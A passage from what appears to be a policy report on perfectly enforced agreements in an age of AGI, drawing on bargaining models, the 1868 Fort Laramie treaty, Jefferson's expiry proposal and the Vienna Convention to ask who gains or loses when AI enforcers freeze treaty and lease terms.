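Finnveden and his co-authors call their arguments about storage and redundancy solid, along with their argument that an institution with overwhelming power could fend off outside threats. They are less certain that people can build AI systems with the intended aims and use the resets and votes to stop those aims from drifting. They know of no credible objection to complete stability but cannot identify and rule out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal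 drift it wanted to avoid.

### Enforced treaties and lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill applies these methods to treaties enforced by AGI. The two countries would verify each other's military and police AI systems. They would also store copies of an AI system that understands the treaty, and regularly reload the original to check the systems that enforce it. He expects both sides would often want such a treaty, though not necessarily a permanent one, because it could spare them the damage of war or economic conflict.

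An enforcer could become permanent even if it was first built to last only a few years. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The process could begin before anyone knows how to make an institution permanent, because each period gives the leaders time to develop the technology they need for the next.

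Whether the process continues indefinitely depends on how quickly the risk of failure falls. The table shows the chance of surviving successive periods of 10, 20, 40 years and so on. In one column, the risk of collapse is 10 percent in every period, while in the other it starts at 10 percent and halves each period.

| Years since the start | Chance of survival, 10 percent risk per period | Chance of survival, risk halves each period |
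| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 30 | 81% | 86% |
| 70 | 73% | 83% |
| 310 | 59% | 82% |
| 10,230 | 35% | 81% |

With a constant risk per period, the arrangement almost certainly collapses eventually, although it may last for thousands of years first. If the risk halves each period, the arrangement has about an 81 percent chance of never collapsing. The halving makes little difference to an agreement that lasts only a few decades, since the two columns differ by just 10 percentage points after 70 years.

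Constitutions show a weak version of this pattern. Elkins and colleagues found that the risk of replacement generally declines with age, but it stays fairly high until a constitution is almost 50 years old. Even old ones can end, as Sweden's did in 1974 after 165 years. MacAskill suggests that some of the liberal values of the United States' founders might still last indefinitely if the country wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into AGI-enforced institutions.

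A stronger party could use an unfair agreement in the same way. The neighbour might spend its early profits from the lithium lease on better sensors and a more durable enforcer. The lease would still end at year sixty, because the enforcer would also apply the end date. But if the lease had made the neighbour rich enough by then to dominate the small country, the neighbour could dictate the terms of a new one.

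### Where the stability claims are weakest

Learning could change an AI system's aims even if every copy and calculation is free of errors. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that people's values seem to be spread across their habits, intuitions and ways of reasoning, all of which change with experience, rather than stored separately. If AI systems are similar, a fact that an enforcer learns for one purpose could alter its aims. Aims also depend on concepts, which can shift. An enforcer whose goal is to protect "revenue from lithium" may have to decide what that means if the mining company starts leasing batteries instead of selling ore.

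A fresh copy of the original system might not know the answer either. If someone in 1850 could have asked the drafters of the fugitive slave clause whether Northern officials had to help slave catchers, they might well have disagreed. Negotiators often choose vague words because they cannot agree on precise ones, and a perfect record of their intentions would preserve the disagreement. The copy also has to rely on whoever describes the new situation to it. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest giving several copies different summaries, with the arguments in different orders, and letting them compare their conclusions. They acknowledge that this would reduce arbitrariness but might not remove it.

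An institution that feared drift above all else could keep its systems away from troublesome questions. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophical research, or halt technological progress so that new situations no longer arose. The authors are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could be stable for millions of years because it could choose to stagnate. A joint enforcer of a lithium lease cannot stop new technologies and companies from appearing, whether or not its original version can interpret them.

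An enforcer also needs enough power to defend itself. "AGI and Lock-in" argues that an institution could survive every outside threat except alien civilizations, but it assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. The paper argues that this would be feasible if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up the institution and gave it the power to defend itself. The enforcer of a port lease between two countries would have no such backing, so a third country could bomb the port or hack the payment system. MacAskill points out that countries could still lock in their own institutions without a global power, and that these could last indefinitely if each country kept its share of power. That might happen if defence became much easier than attack, but periods when defence had the advantage have been temporary so far.

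However, most agreements can do harm without lasting millions of years. An unfair lease that lasted sixty years would cover most of a person's life, and an enforcer could uphold it for that long without completely solving the problem of drift. Its aims would only have to change more slowly than those of the governments and courts that used to enforce agreements.

### What incomplete enforcement protects

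Jonathan Zittrain argues against perfect enforcement in *The Future of the Internet* (2008), using the example of devices that their makers can still control after selling them. In 2006, a federal court in Texas found that EchoStar's television recorders infringed a rival's patent, and ordered the company to switch off the recording function in most of the machines already in customers' homes. An appeals court suspended the order. With older technology, EchoStar would have paid damages and its customers would have kept recorders that worked. Because EchoStar could disable the recorders remotely, the order would have affected customers who had taken no part in the case, without giving them time to object first.

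Zittrain also values the gap between what a law says and how officials apply it, which lets a police officer overlook a harmless breach or a jury refuse to convict. Lawmakers can learn from such decisions that a rule is bad, much as they can from the disobedience that Custers defends. According to Wingert, the drafters of the 1850 Fugitive Slave Act wanted quick hearings that favoured the slaveholder. Yet in 1853 a commissioner in Pittsburgh released Calvin Jones after Black residents testified that they had known him long before his supposed escape. A machine that followed the drafters' intentions exactly would probably have sent Jones into slavery.

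This argument depends on who takes advantage of gaps in enforcement. The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 forbade the states to deny anyone the vote because of race. For decades, Southern officials kept most Black citizens from voting through unfair tests, poll taxes and tolerance of violence, and juries rarely convicted the people who attacked them. Local resistance weakened this amendment far more than it had weakened the fugitive slave clause, until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965 and the federal government sent its own examiners to register voters. An enforcer that local officials could not obstruct would have benefited Black Southerners from 1870 onward.

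## How expected permanence changes what parties sign

The Northern states accepted the fugitive slave clause without settling who would enforce it. If they had expected enforcement that nobody could obstruct, they might have refused the clause or asked for more in return. Perfect enforcement would therefore change what people agree to, as well as making their agreements permanent. Parties bargain harder over terms they expect to last, and some would refuse terms they would have accepted if they could break them later.

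### Holding out for better terms

The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce but can be harder to reach. Enforcement is easier because a state that cheats loses more future benefits, which had led other scholars to conclude that a long future makes cooperation easier. Agreement can be harder to reach because whoever gets the better terms will enjoy them for longer.

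In his model, two states can choose between two deals. State 1 would get x under one deal and a smaller amount y under the other, and state 2 would get the rest of one unit a year. Both states prefer either deal to none, so each waits for the other to give in. Waiting costs them c₁ and c₂ a year, and both discount future benefits at a yearly rate r. Unless one of them gives in immediately, the average delay in years is

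(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

In Fearon's example, each deal gives everything to one side, and the better deal is worth one unit a year more to a state than the worse one. Waiting costs each state 5 units a year. The states take one year on average to agree if the discount rate is 10 percent, two years if it is 5 percent, and ten years if it is 1 percent. They hold out longer at lower rates because the extra unit a year adds up to more, 10 units at 10 percent but 100 units at 1 percent. Discount rates are hard to measure, so Fearon uses the expected life of an agreement as a rough guide. Parties that expect an agreement to last probably discount its later benefits only a little, since they see little chance of an early collapse.

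In another version of the model, each state knows how much waiting hurts it, but not how much it hurts the other. The state that is hurt less then waits longer and gets the better deal. In the lithium case, the neighbour could wait for years, but the small country will run out of money within a month. A sixty-year lease makes good terms more valuable to both, but only the neighbour can hold out for them.

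Firm enforcement also makes more unequal deals possible. Suppose a state that cheats gets 1.5 units a year until the other side notices, after which cooperation ends and each loses 0.1 units a year. With a discount rate of 10 percent, an even split of one unit a year survives if the parties can detect cheating within about 4.7 years. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 survives only if they can detect it within about 16 months, because the state that gets 0.1 has more to gain by cheating. So when detection is slow, a strong party has to offer fairly good terms to keep a weaker one from cheating. AI monitoring that caught cheating within a day would remove this reason to offer good terms.

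Fearon's evidence comes mainly from trade talks and arms control. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. In 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, opposed giving up American bargaining power for little in return because he expected the Soviet economy to buckle first under the arms race. Central banks, by contrast, usually agree quickly when they plan a brief intervention in currency markets. Fearon offers these cases as a preliminary check. Long-lasting treaties also tend to be more complicated, which could itself slow negotiations.

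Sometimes the main obstacle is enforcement rather than bargaining. Drezner (2000) found that joint economic sanctions fail mostly because firms evade them or governments drop out, so better enforcement would help. Fearon's model is also limited because it allows only two deals. If the parties can propose any compromise and know each other's costs, they typically agree at once. If they don't know each other's costs, long delays remain possible, because waiting may be the only way for a party to prove that it can hold out. AI delegates could exchange many offers in a second without proving this.

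### Signing at the peak of one's power

Permanence matters most when the parties can see that power is shifting. Suppose A and B divide 100 units a year for forty years, and A is now at its most powerful. Under weak enforcement, B would get 20 units a year for the first ten years and 50 a year once it has caught up. A would like to sign permanent terms immediately that give it 80 units a year and B 20. B should refuse, because it would average 42.5 units a year under weak enforcement. If neither party discounts the future, the only permanent split that leaves neither worse off is 57.5 for A and 42.5 for B.

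If both sides foresee the change in power, they can allow for it in the permanent terms, and B then loses nothing overall when the terms freeze. This is a serious objection to the worry about perfect enforcement, which depends on the frozen terms being the ones that today's balance of power would produce.

But B may not foresee that it will catch up, or it may need money now. A government that discounts the future at 10 percent a year would accept any permanent share above about 31 units. And B can refuse permanent terms only if it can manage without a deal or get a shorter one. In the lithium case, the neighbour offered a sixty-year lease to a government a month from default.

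### The Treaty of Fort Laramie

In a weakly enforced agreement, the strong party can break its promises too. The United States made several hundred treaties with Native American nations before Congress ended the practice in 1871, and it broke many of them. An 1851 treaty gave the nations of the northern Plains guarantees that did not last through the following decade, according to Wyoming Almanac's *Three Important 19th Century Treaties*.

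A second treaty at Fort Laramie, in April 1868, ended Red Cloud's War, which Ellis's *Treaty of Fort Laramie* dates to 1866 and 1867. The Sioux negotiated from unusual strength. According to Teaching American History's *Fort Laramie Treaty*, the United States agreed to close the Bozeman Trail, a road through their hunting grounds, and abandon the forts that protected it. The National Archives' text, *Treaty of Fort Laramie (1868)*, reserved most of the western half of today's South Dakota, including the sacred Black Hills, for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. They could give up any of this land only if three quarters of their adult men signed. In return, they accepted the railroads and gave up their claims to live elsewhere.

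The treaty's enforcement provisions favoured the United States. If a Sioux man harmed an American and his people refused to hand him over, the government could compensate the victim from the money and goods it owed the Sioux. If an American harmed a Sioux, the victim had to bring proof to a federal agent and wait for officials in Washington to act. In 1873, after Sioux warriors killed many members of a Pawnee hunting party, the government made the Sioux pay compensation. Until 2009, nobody won a trial under the clause that protected the Sioux.

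In 1874 General George Custer led an expedition into the Black Hills with miners looking for gold. They found it, and more miners followed and demanded protection from the army. The army soon received orders to move against Sioux bands who were hunting as the treaty allowed. Sioux and Cheyenne fighters wiped out Custer's detachment at the Little Bighorn in 1876, but the government confiscated the Black Hills the next year. Only about a tenth of the adult Sioux men had signed the agreement that gave up the land. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, including interest. The Sioux nations have refused the money because they want the land.

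An enforcer that neither side could override would have kept the miners out and let the Sioux keep the Black Hills. It would also have held the Sioux to terms that many of them disliked, such as compulsory schooling for their children. It would not have preserved the hunting rights outside the reservation that the treaty seemed to promise, because those lasted only as long as there were enough buffalo "to justify the chase", and commercial hunters were rapidly killing the herds.

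The Sioux might not have received the same treaty, however. The United States was growing quickly, like B in the forty-year example, and if it had expected to be held to its promises, it might have offered a smaller reservation or kept the forts. Even so, a smaller reservation that lasted would probably have been worth more to the Sioux than a larger one, much of which they lost after nine years.

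### Promises that cannot bind the future winner

If a weaker party expects a promise to fail later, it may choose to fight now. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), compares states to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer a peaceful life to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. They may fail to reach a bargain that both prefer to fighting because nobody can enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

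The problem can be especially severe when power is about to shift. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a condition under which such a shift leads to war. A version of the 100-unit example can illustrate it. Suppose A has an 80 percent chance of winning a war against B, and the winner takes everything. War permanently destroys a fifth of yearly output, so fighting is worth 64 units a year to A and 16 to B. Next year, B's chance of winning will rise from 20 to 60 percent.

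From then on, B could get 48 units a year by fighting, so it would accept nothing less, leaving A at most 52. B could offer A all 100 units this year to keep the peace. But if each year counts for 10 percent less than the one before, 100 units now and 52 in every later year are worth only about 57 units a year to A. A therefore attacks while it can still expect 64.

Both would be better off with a permanent split of 70 and 30. B would gladly promise that split today, but would demand at least 48 units once it was strong. In Powell's model, war follows when the change in what the rising side could get by fighting exceeds what the two sides save by staying at peace. Here the change is 32 units a year before discounting and about 27 afterward, more than the 20 they save through peace. If B's chance of winning rose by only 4 percentage points a year, the change in any one year would be far too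 small to make A attack.

A treaty that both sides knew they could not break would prevent this war. B would later regret the treaty, since it would get 30 units a year when it could get at least 48 by threatening to fight. But without the treaty, A would have attacked, and B would have expected only 16. So whether perfect enforcement harmed B depends on whether the alternative was a better deal later or a war now.

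*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. AI could shift power much faster than ordinary economic growth does, and Powell's model predicts war when power shifts rapidly. Arms limits could slow the shift, but they would need enforcement too.

The model does not explain every war. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that a rising state in the standard models keeps the peace while its power grows, yet Germany and Japan were rising states when they went to war in the Second World War. Enforcement would not prevent every war that the model does explain. Powell also shows that the leaders of one faction may start a war because victory would help them stay in power at home. An agreement between two states would not remove that motive unless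 it also protected those leaders from their domestic rivals.

### Two powers with equal odds

Forethought's example of the United States and China has a similar structure, except that neither side knows who will win the AI race. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of resources, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0.

A side with probability p of winning has an average utility of 4p, so it values the gamble at 10^(4p) units, which is 100 at even odds. It will reject any treaty that gives it less. The gain from a treaty is what remains of the 10,000 units after both sides get their minimum. The last column of the table shows what the weaker side would get if the two sides split this gain equally.

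| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Weaker side's minimum | Gain from a treaty | Weaker side's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 3,011 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 1,846 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 440 |

The gain shrinks because a treaty works like insurance against losing the race. A side that is 99 percent sure to win has little need for insurance and will give up little for it. Once the race is over, the winner has no reason to sign.

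Delay lowers the average gain even if news might bring the odds closer together. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance, and news next year will change it to either 95 or 65 percent, with equal probability. A treaty now would gain about 8,400 units. A treaty after the news would gain about 3,700 at 95 percent or 9,600 at 65 percent, an average of about 6,600.

The leader may still want to wait. If the two sides always split the gain equally, the leader would get about 5,800 units by signing today, but waiting until next year is worth as much to it as a guaranteed 6,500. For the weaker side, waiting is worth only about 3,000, compared with 4,200 today. The weaker side can therefore offer the leader more to sign now. A treaty that gives the leader 6,700 and the weaker side 3,300 is better for both than waiting. So the leader's prospects affect the terms even though neither side yet knows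 who will win.

These results depend heavily on how much each side dislikes risk. A government that valued every unit equally would consider the gamble at even odds worth 5,000.5 units, slightly more than an even split, so it would have no reason to sign. Sides that dislike risk can disagree widely about the odds and still reach a treaty. If each believes it has a 90 percent chance of winning, each will accept anything above 3,981 units, so an even split still works. If each believes it has a 95 percent chance, they need more than 12,600 units between them, and no treaty is possible. Such overconfidence has led to war. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty.

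Fearon's argument about delay also applies especially strongly here. At even odds, any split that gives each side more than 100 units is better for both than no treaty, so each could gain thousands of units by holding out. Trade negotiators made concessions when they knew a deadline was approaching. But perhaps nobody will know in advance when the AI race will become one-sided, and the two powers could still be bargaining when it does. They would also need a reliable enforcer by then, such as one they had built together, and Forethought concedes that enforcement methods would be relatively untested so early.

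### Who gains when the terms freeze

These cases suggest that fixed terms help a party whose power will fall and harm one whose power will rise, compared with terms that adjust as power shifts.

Several historical cases fit this rule. The Sioux lost power after 1868 and would have gained if the treaty had held. Panama gained power after 1903, and firm enforcement would have kept it from recovering the canal. The Latin American governments in Guasch's study were strong while firms competed for a concession and weak once they depended on the winner, so holding it to its bid would often have helped them and their citizens. Germany's creditors became less able and willing to collect reparations, so enforcing those terms would have helped French and Belgian victims of the war. The rule doesn't show whether the party that gains from enforcement deserves to.

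This rule also doesn't depend on which party was weak at signing. A weak party that will become weaker needs firm enforcement more than anyone. An empire headed for decline would also benefit if it could freeze its borders and tribute at the height of its power.

The rule needs two qualifications. First, if the parties foresaw the shift and allowed for it in the terms, as in the split of 57.5 and 42.5, only unexpected changes make one of them better or worse off over the whole period. Second, the rule compares frozen terms with terms that would otherwise have changed. If the alternative was a war or no agreement, even a rising party can gain from firm enforcement. In the lithium case, the small country's power will rise, but it might never have received the neighbour's cash without a lease the neighbour could rely on.

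### Who may lose bargaining power to AI

Workers are the clearest example of a group that may lose power, because much of their bargaining power comes from employers needing their labour. Citizens could lose power over their governments for the same reason, if machines replaced soldiers and officials. States that fall behind in AI may lose power to those that lead. Companies and governments that control advanced AI would gain power, and so might owners of things that AI cannot easily multiply, such as land or lithium deposits.

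The rule implies that workers and lagging states should want binding promises soon, while they still have something to bargain with. Suppose workers now receive 60 of 100 units of output and expect 10 of 300 once machines have replaced them. An enforced promise of a quarter of all output would give them 75 units after the change. But owners who expect 290 units have little reason to accept 225 if they can wait. They would have more reason to sign if they feared strikes or unrest before the change, or were unsure which of them would still own anything valuable after it.

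People who sign early also sign before they understand what they are giving up. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government distributed vouchers for shares in the nation's wealth equally among its citizens. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought worries that similar mistakes in an age of advanced AI could be practically impossible to recover from, because people might be unable to earn the wealth back by working. A loyal AI delegate could explain what a claim on future resources might be worth, but this would help less if its principal had to sell the claim to buy food.

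### People who were not at the table

The 1868 treaty also shows how an agreement can harm people who take no part in it. Its boundaries included land that the United States had already promised to the Ponca, a smaller nation that did not sign. Instead of correcting the mistake, the government forced the Ponca to move to what is now Oklahoma in 1877, and many of them died. An enforcer that applied only the text of the 1868 treaty would have upheld the mistake, while one that also applied the Ponca's own treaty would have faced two valid promises of the same land.

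In Forethought's example, the treaty divides all future resources between the United States and China and leaves nothing for other countries. Those countries lose nothing if one power would otherwise have taken everything. But if the race would have ended without a clear winner, the treaty takes away their chance to trade with both powers and play them off against each other. Forethought argues that outsiders would still benefit from having two centres of power instead of one, which is plausible if people could move between them.

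Even small parties that are included in negotiations may have to accept poor terms to stay in them. Fearon notes that when talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany threatened to create a free trade area without Britain. The threat of exclusion encourages agreement, but it is more frightening when the agreement is permanent. A small country might accept a tiny permanent share because it expects that the others would otherwise sign without it and leave it with nothing.

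Later generations cannot negotiate. In the forty-year example, B's impatient government would accept 31 units a year. Its citizens would get 11 more units a year than otherwise for the first ten years, and 19 fewer a year for the next thirty. Most of those who lose might be children or not yet born when the government signs. Under weak enforcement, they could renegotiate or break the agreement, as Buchanan expected of the founders' sons. A would know this and offer the present government less. Perfect enforcement therefore makes it easier for a government to trade away what its successors would otherwise have had. An AI delegate that pursues the government's aims will object only if the government cares about its successors.

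Later generations can also gain from an agreement their ancestors made, if they would have had less power than their ancestors did. The Sioux children of 1868 had no say in that year's treaty, but they would have lived in the Black Hills if the United States had honored it.

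## Terms that keep an enforced agreement open to change

Later generations could keep their freedom if every agreement ended before they inherited it. In a September 1789 letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson argued that no generation has the right to bind the next. He wrote that the earth "belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning they may use it and enjoy what it produces but may not burden it for those who come after. He concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should expire after 19 years.

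An expiry date is the simplest way to keep an enforced agreement open to change. A perfect enforcer would stop on that date as reliably as it had enforced the terms until then. The alternatives differ mainly in who can start a change and what happens if the parties cannot agree on one.

### Expiry dates

To find the right term, Jefferson imagined a generation whose members all come of age at 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could pledge their land for 34 years, but at 54 for only one. Real populations gain and lose members every day, so he looked for the point at which most of the adults alive at signing would be dead. He calculated 18 years and 8 months from a French table of 23,994 deaths, and rounded this up to 19 years. The same method would give a longer term with modern life expectancy, but one well short of the lithium lease's sixty years.

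Jefferson imagined a French king who borrows from lenders in Genoa, pays no interest for 19 years, and promises 12⅝ percent a year forever after that. These terms are equivalent to an ordinary 5 percent loan. A debt that grows at 5 percent a year is about two and a half times its original size after 19 years, and 5 percent of that is about 12⅝ percent of the original. The lenders are not overcharging anyone, but the people who spend the money are dead or dying when the payments start.

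Jefferson argued that it is much harder for the next generation to repeal a bad law than to let it lapse, because representation is unequal, factions take over assemblies and bribes corrupt them. His argument is even stronger for two states under a perfectly enforced treaty, since the weaker state has no power to repeal it.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that some debts pay for things that later generations enjoy, such as improved land or the defeat of an invader. Heirs who take the benefit should bear the cost, and 19 years may be too short to repay it. He added that the obstacles to repeal that Jefferson described would also obstruct renewal, so laws that people still needed could lapse, and property rights with them. Property would lose value as each expiry date approached, and shrewd people would profit from everyone else's uncertainty. Madison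 nevertheless thought Jefferson's principle could usefully restrain the living from burdening their successors.

The neighbour's mine is an improvement of the kind Madison had in mind. If the mine costs 100 units to open and earns 10 a year, a neighbour that discounts the future at 5 percent a year recovers its money in about 14 years. At 8 percent it needs about 21 years. A 19-year limit would therefore prevent the investment at 8 percent but not at 5 percent.

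Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), which MacAskill also wrote, revives Jefferson's idea for the period around AGI. Any major new law or institution would lapse after, say, 20 years unless people reauthorized it. MacAskill finds this most compelling where people do not yet know what a good decision looks like, as with the rights of AI systems or the use of resources in space. He adds that the term could be measured in computation instead of years, because a 20-year term might end far too late if AI packed a century of change into a decade. But a party could then bring the end forward by running pointless calculations, or delay it by hiding its data centres.

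### Interim agreements and reviews

Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 under interim agreements. Their temporary status helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and negotiations over definitive agreements began in 1969 and took four years, as Forethought recounts. The American member started with about 61 percent of the votes. The definitive agreements tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and capped any member's votes at 40 percent.

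Intelsat is an encouraging case because the weaker members joined early and later got better terms. But the interim terms stayed in force throughout the four years of talks, so the United States lost little from delay. By then its partners were using the network more and some were planning their own satellites, which probably helped them get better terms as much as the agreement's interim status did.

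Forethought suggests that the United States and China could proceed in similar stages. A first treaty would cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, and both sides would commit to negotiate over the rest near the end of that period. This would limit how much a bad first bargain could settle. An enforcer could make both governments attend the later talks but could not make them agree, so the result depends heavily on what happens if the talks fail.

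The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 set aside territorial claims, banned military activity, and provided for a review after 30 years. Forethought attributes the review partly to the signatories' uncertainty about the value of Antarctic resources, and thinks it may have made the treaty possible. The treaty does not lapse if a review fails. Since 1991, however, any government with a vote in running the treaty has been able to call a conference at which a majority can approve amendments. If an approved amendment does not take effect within two years, any party may withdraw. No government called the conference in the first three decades after 1991, but the right to a review can reassure a party even if it never uses it.

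In the lithium case, a review in year thirty would achieve little if the old terms continued whenever the talks failed, because the neighbour would refuse any change. If the lease ended when the talks failed, the neighbour would have to make an offer.

### Shares that follow later conditions

Some changes can happen without another negotiation. Suppose the mine sells ore worth 100 units a year at the original price, and 1,000 at ten times that price. A flat royalty of 4 percent rises from 4 units to 40. If the lease instead gave the small country 4 percent of the first 200 units and 30 percent of everything above that, the royalty would rise to 248. The enforcer would calculate the royalty from the market price, and the neighbour could not object because it had agreed to the formula.

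A party may ask for little in return for accepting a clause that takes effect only after an event it considers unlikely. Forethought proposes "if... then" rules for space for this reason, such as limits that begin only when the space economy reaches 1 percent of the size of Earth's.

A formula can respond only to what its drafters thought of measuring. A royalty tied to the price of lithium does not adjust if the ore turns out to contain something more valuable. An example from Forethought illustrates a less obvious danger, although Forethought presents the deal as good for both sides. Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the future is rich and 10 if it is poor, and the two futures are equally likely. Bob dislikes risk and Annie doesn't mind it, so Bob promises Annie 30 units in the rich future and she promises him 8 in the poor one. For Bob, the deal raises the value of his prospects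 from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to about 35.5. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66.

A poor country is like Bob, and its loyal delegate might rightly advise it to trade its share of any boom for a guaranteed minimum. By year forty, that deal would look even more unfair than the flat 4 percent does. A share tied to later conditions helps a weak party keep up with rising prices only if that party can bear some of the risk.

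### A right to leave at a fixed price

An agreement can also let a party leave at any time for a sum fixed at signing, which serves as the penalty P in the limited-commitment models. When enforcement is weak, P depends on how courts and neighbours happen to react, but perfect enforcement lets the parties set it at any level and rely on it.

In the 100-unit example, a right to leave by paying 10 units a year would work like the earlier penalty of 10, raising B's share from 20 to 25 once its outside option reached 35. B could get this increase just by threatening to leave, and it would need nobody's permission to make the threat. The right also limits what A can charge for B's release when the two would produce more apart. In the earlier case where B could make 60 units alone and A could make 50, B would pay 10 for its release instead of 35, and keep 50.

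The price is difficult to set because the neighbour will not open the mine if the price is too low, and nobody will ever pay it if it is too high. A sensible price would start near the neighbour's full investment plus a reasonable profit, and fall each year as the mine paid for itself. Britain tried a different formula in the Railway Act of 1844, which let the government buy new lines after 21 years for 25 times their recent annual profits. The government never used the power. A price that rises with profits protects the investor well, but it is highest in the years when the other side most wants to leave.

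The small country would also need money to pay for leaving. By year forty another buyer would probably advance the money in return for the next lease, but the right to leave is of little use to a party that is still too poor to pay. If the neighbour has the same right, it can leave when lithium prices collapse, which is when the small country most needs the royalties.

### Caps on what a party can pledge

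A cap on how much a person can pledge applies at signing and needs no later decision. Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to pledge more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources, at least early on. Under such a rule, Russians who sold their vouchers for trivial sums in the 1990s would have kept nine tenths of them. An enforcer could refuse to execute a larger pledge, but it would need a record of everything each person had already promised, including promises disguised as loans.

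Private law already limits some pledges of this kind, though states face no comparable limit. In most common-law countries, as Forethought notes, people generally cannot sign away income they expect from a contract that does not exist yet.

If a cap had let the small country lease only a tenth of its deposit, it could have auctioned the rest in year forty. But a tenth of the deposit might have raised only a tenth of the cash, and the government would have defaulted within the month. A cap protects impatient or confused people much better than desperate ones. It could also block the largest beneficial deals, such as a treaty in which two powers share everything that either might win.

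### A later and better-informed judge

Forethought also considers letting a future AI model cancel a deal. When signing, the parties would agree how to choose the model, what to ask it and when. They might require it to pass tests of fairness and rigour first. If the model found that the deal had been poorly conceived, the enforcer would stop applying the deal.

The judge would have to distinguish a mistake from bad luck. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has lost money, but the purchase was sensible, and insurance would be impossible if every such customer could cancel afterwards. Forethought therefore wants the judge to ask whether a party seriously misjudged the terms given what it could have known at the time. It acknowledges that a voluntary clause would not help the people most likely to sign rash deals, and suggests the law could make some version of the clause compulsory.

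This standard would not release the small country, whose government was right to sign. A judge could instead ask whether two equally powerful parties would have accepted similar terms. That test matches this report's definition of an unfair agreement, but it would put nearly every contract between unequal parties in doubt. The neighbour would pay much less for a lease that a machine might cancel in year twenty. The parties would also have to decide who keeps the mine and whether the small country must return the original cash.

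### What courts refuse to enforce

Courts can refuse to enforce a contract, whatever its text says, on grounds such as duress and unconscionability. Duress roughly means an improper threat that left a party no reasonable alternative. To judge unconscionability, American courts usually ask both how the bargain came about and how one-sided it is, and they assess it as it stood when it was signed. The neighbour threatened nobody, so there was no duress, and a price rise forty years later would not make the bargain unconscionable.

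Courts are also reluctant to make anyone work, so in effect every worker has a right to leave, though they may have to pay for it. If an opera singer breaks her contract, an English or American court may make her pay damages or forbid her to sing for a rival, but it won't order her to perform. In 1911 the US Supreme Court struck down an Alabama law that had helped to send a farm worker, Alonzo Bailey, to prison. He had taken an advance of 15 dollars on wages of 12 dollars a month and left without repaying it. Under the ruling, his employer could still sue for the money, but the state could not use the criminal law to force him to work off the debt.

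These doctrines protect people at little expense because collecting a debt normally requires a court. A lender with an outrageous contract has to sue, and the borrower wins if the judge refuses to enforce it. With automatic execution, the borrower has to sue instead, because the enforcer has already deducted the money or locked the equipment. The borrower must find a court with authority over the system, pay for a lawyer and try to get the money back.

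### Coerced treaties and changed circumstances

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains two similar protections for states. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. Some governments wanted the article to also cover economic and political pressure, but the conference condemned such pressure only in a separate declaration. The lithium lease would therefore be valid even if the neighbour had helped cause the small country's financial crisis.

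Article 62 lets a state withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. The state cannot withdraw on this ground if the treaty fixes a boundary or if its own breach caused the change. Courts apply these conditions strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to leave a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube, although both countries had since abandoned communism and Czechoslovakia no longer existed. Article 62 would probably not help the small country after a tenfold rise in the price of lithium, because the rise makes its promise more costly but the country still has to hand over the same ore.

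An AI enforcer might not apply even these narrow exceptions by default. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that agents could interpret treaties by Articles 31 to 33 of the same convention. They would start from the ordinary meaning of the words in context and the treaty's purpose, and would also consider how the parties had since applied it and any other relevant rules of international law. They could consider the circumstances of the treaty's signing in some cases, such as when the meaning remained obscure or the result was absurd.

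Those rules cover what a treaty means, while Articles 52 and 62, which the article's main text does not discuss, determine whether it still binds anyone. An agent could follow every rule of interpretation and still carry out a treaty that one government signed under threat of force. The article even allows states to direct their agents to follow a document that is not legally binding, so the agents' obedience would not depend on whether the document had legal force.

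The same is true of leaving an agreement. *Treaty-Following AI* lists withdrawal clauses, fixed durations and renewal conditions among the ordinary parts of a treaty, but leaves open when such treaties should allow a party to withdraw. An agent would apply an exit clause in the text but would have no reason to supply a missing one.

The parties could fix this by instructing their agents to stop enforcing a treaty once a named tribunal finds that Article 52 or 62 applies. Letting each side's agents decide would be risky, because the agents of a government that wanted to leave might soon conclude that its circumstances had fundamentally changed. The article suggests that a tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases in advance. For example, the tribunal could decide in the lease's first year what a tenfold price rise would mean, before either side knew whether the ruling would benefit it.

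### Why the stronger party may refuse

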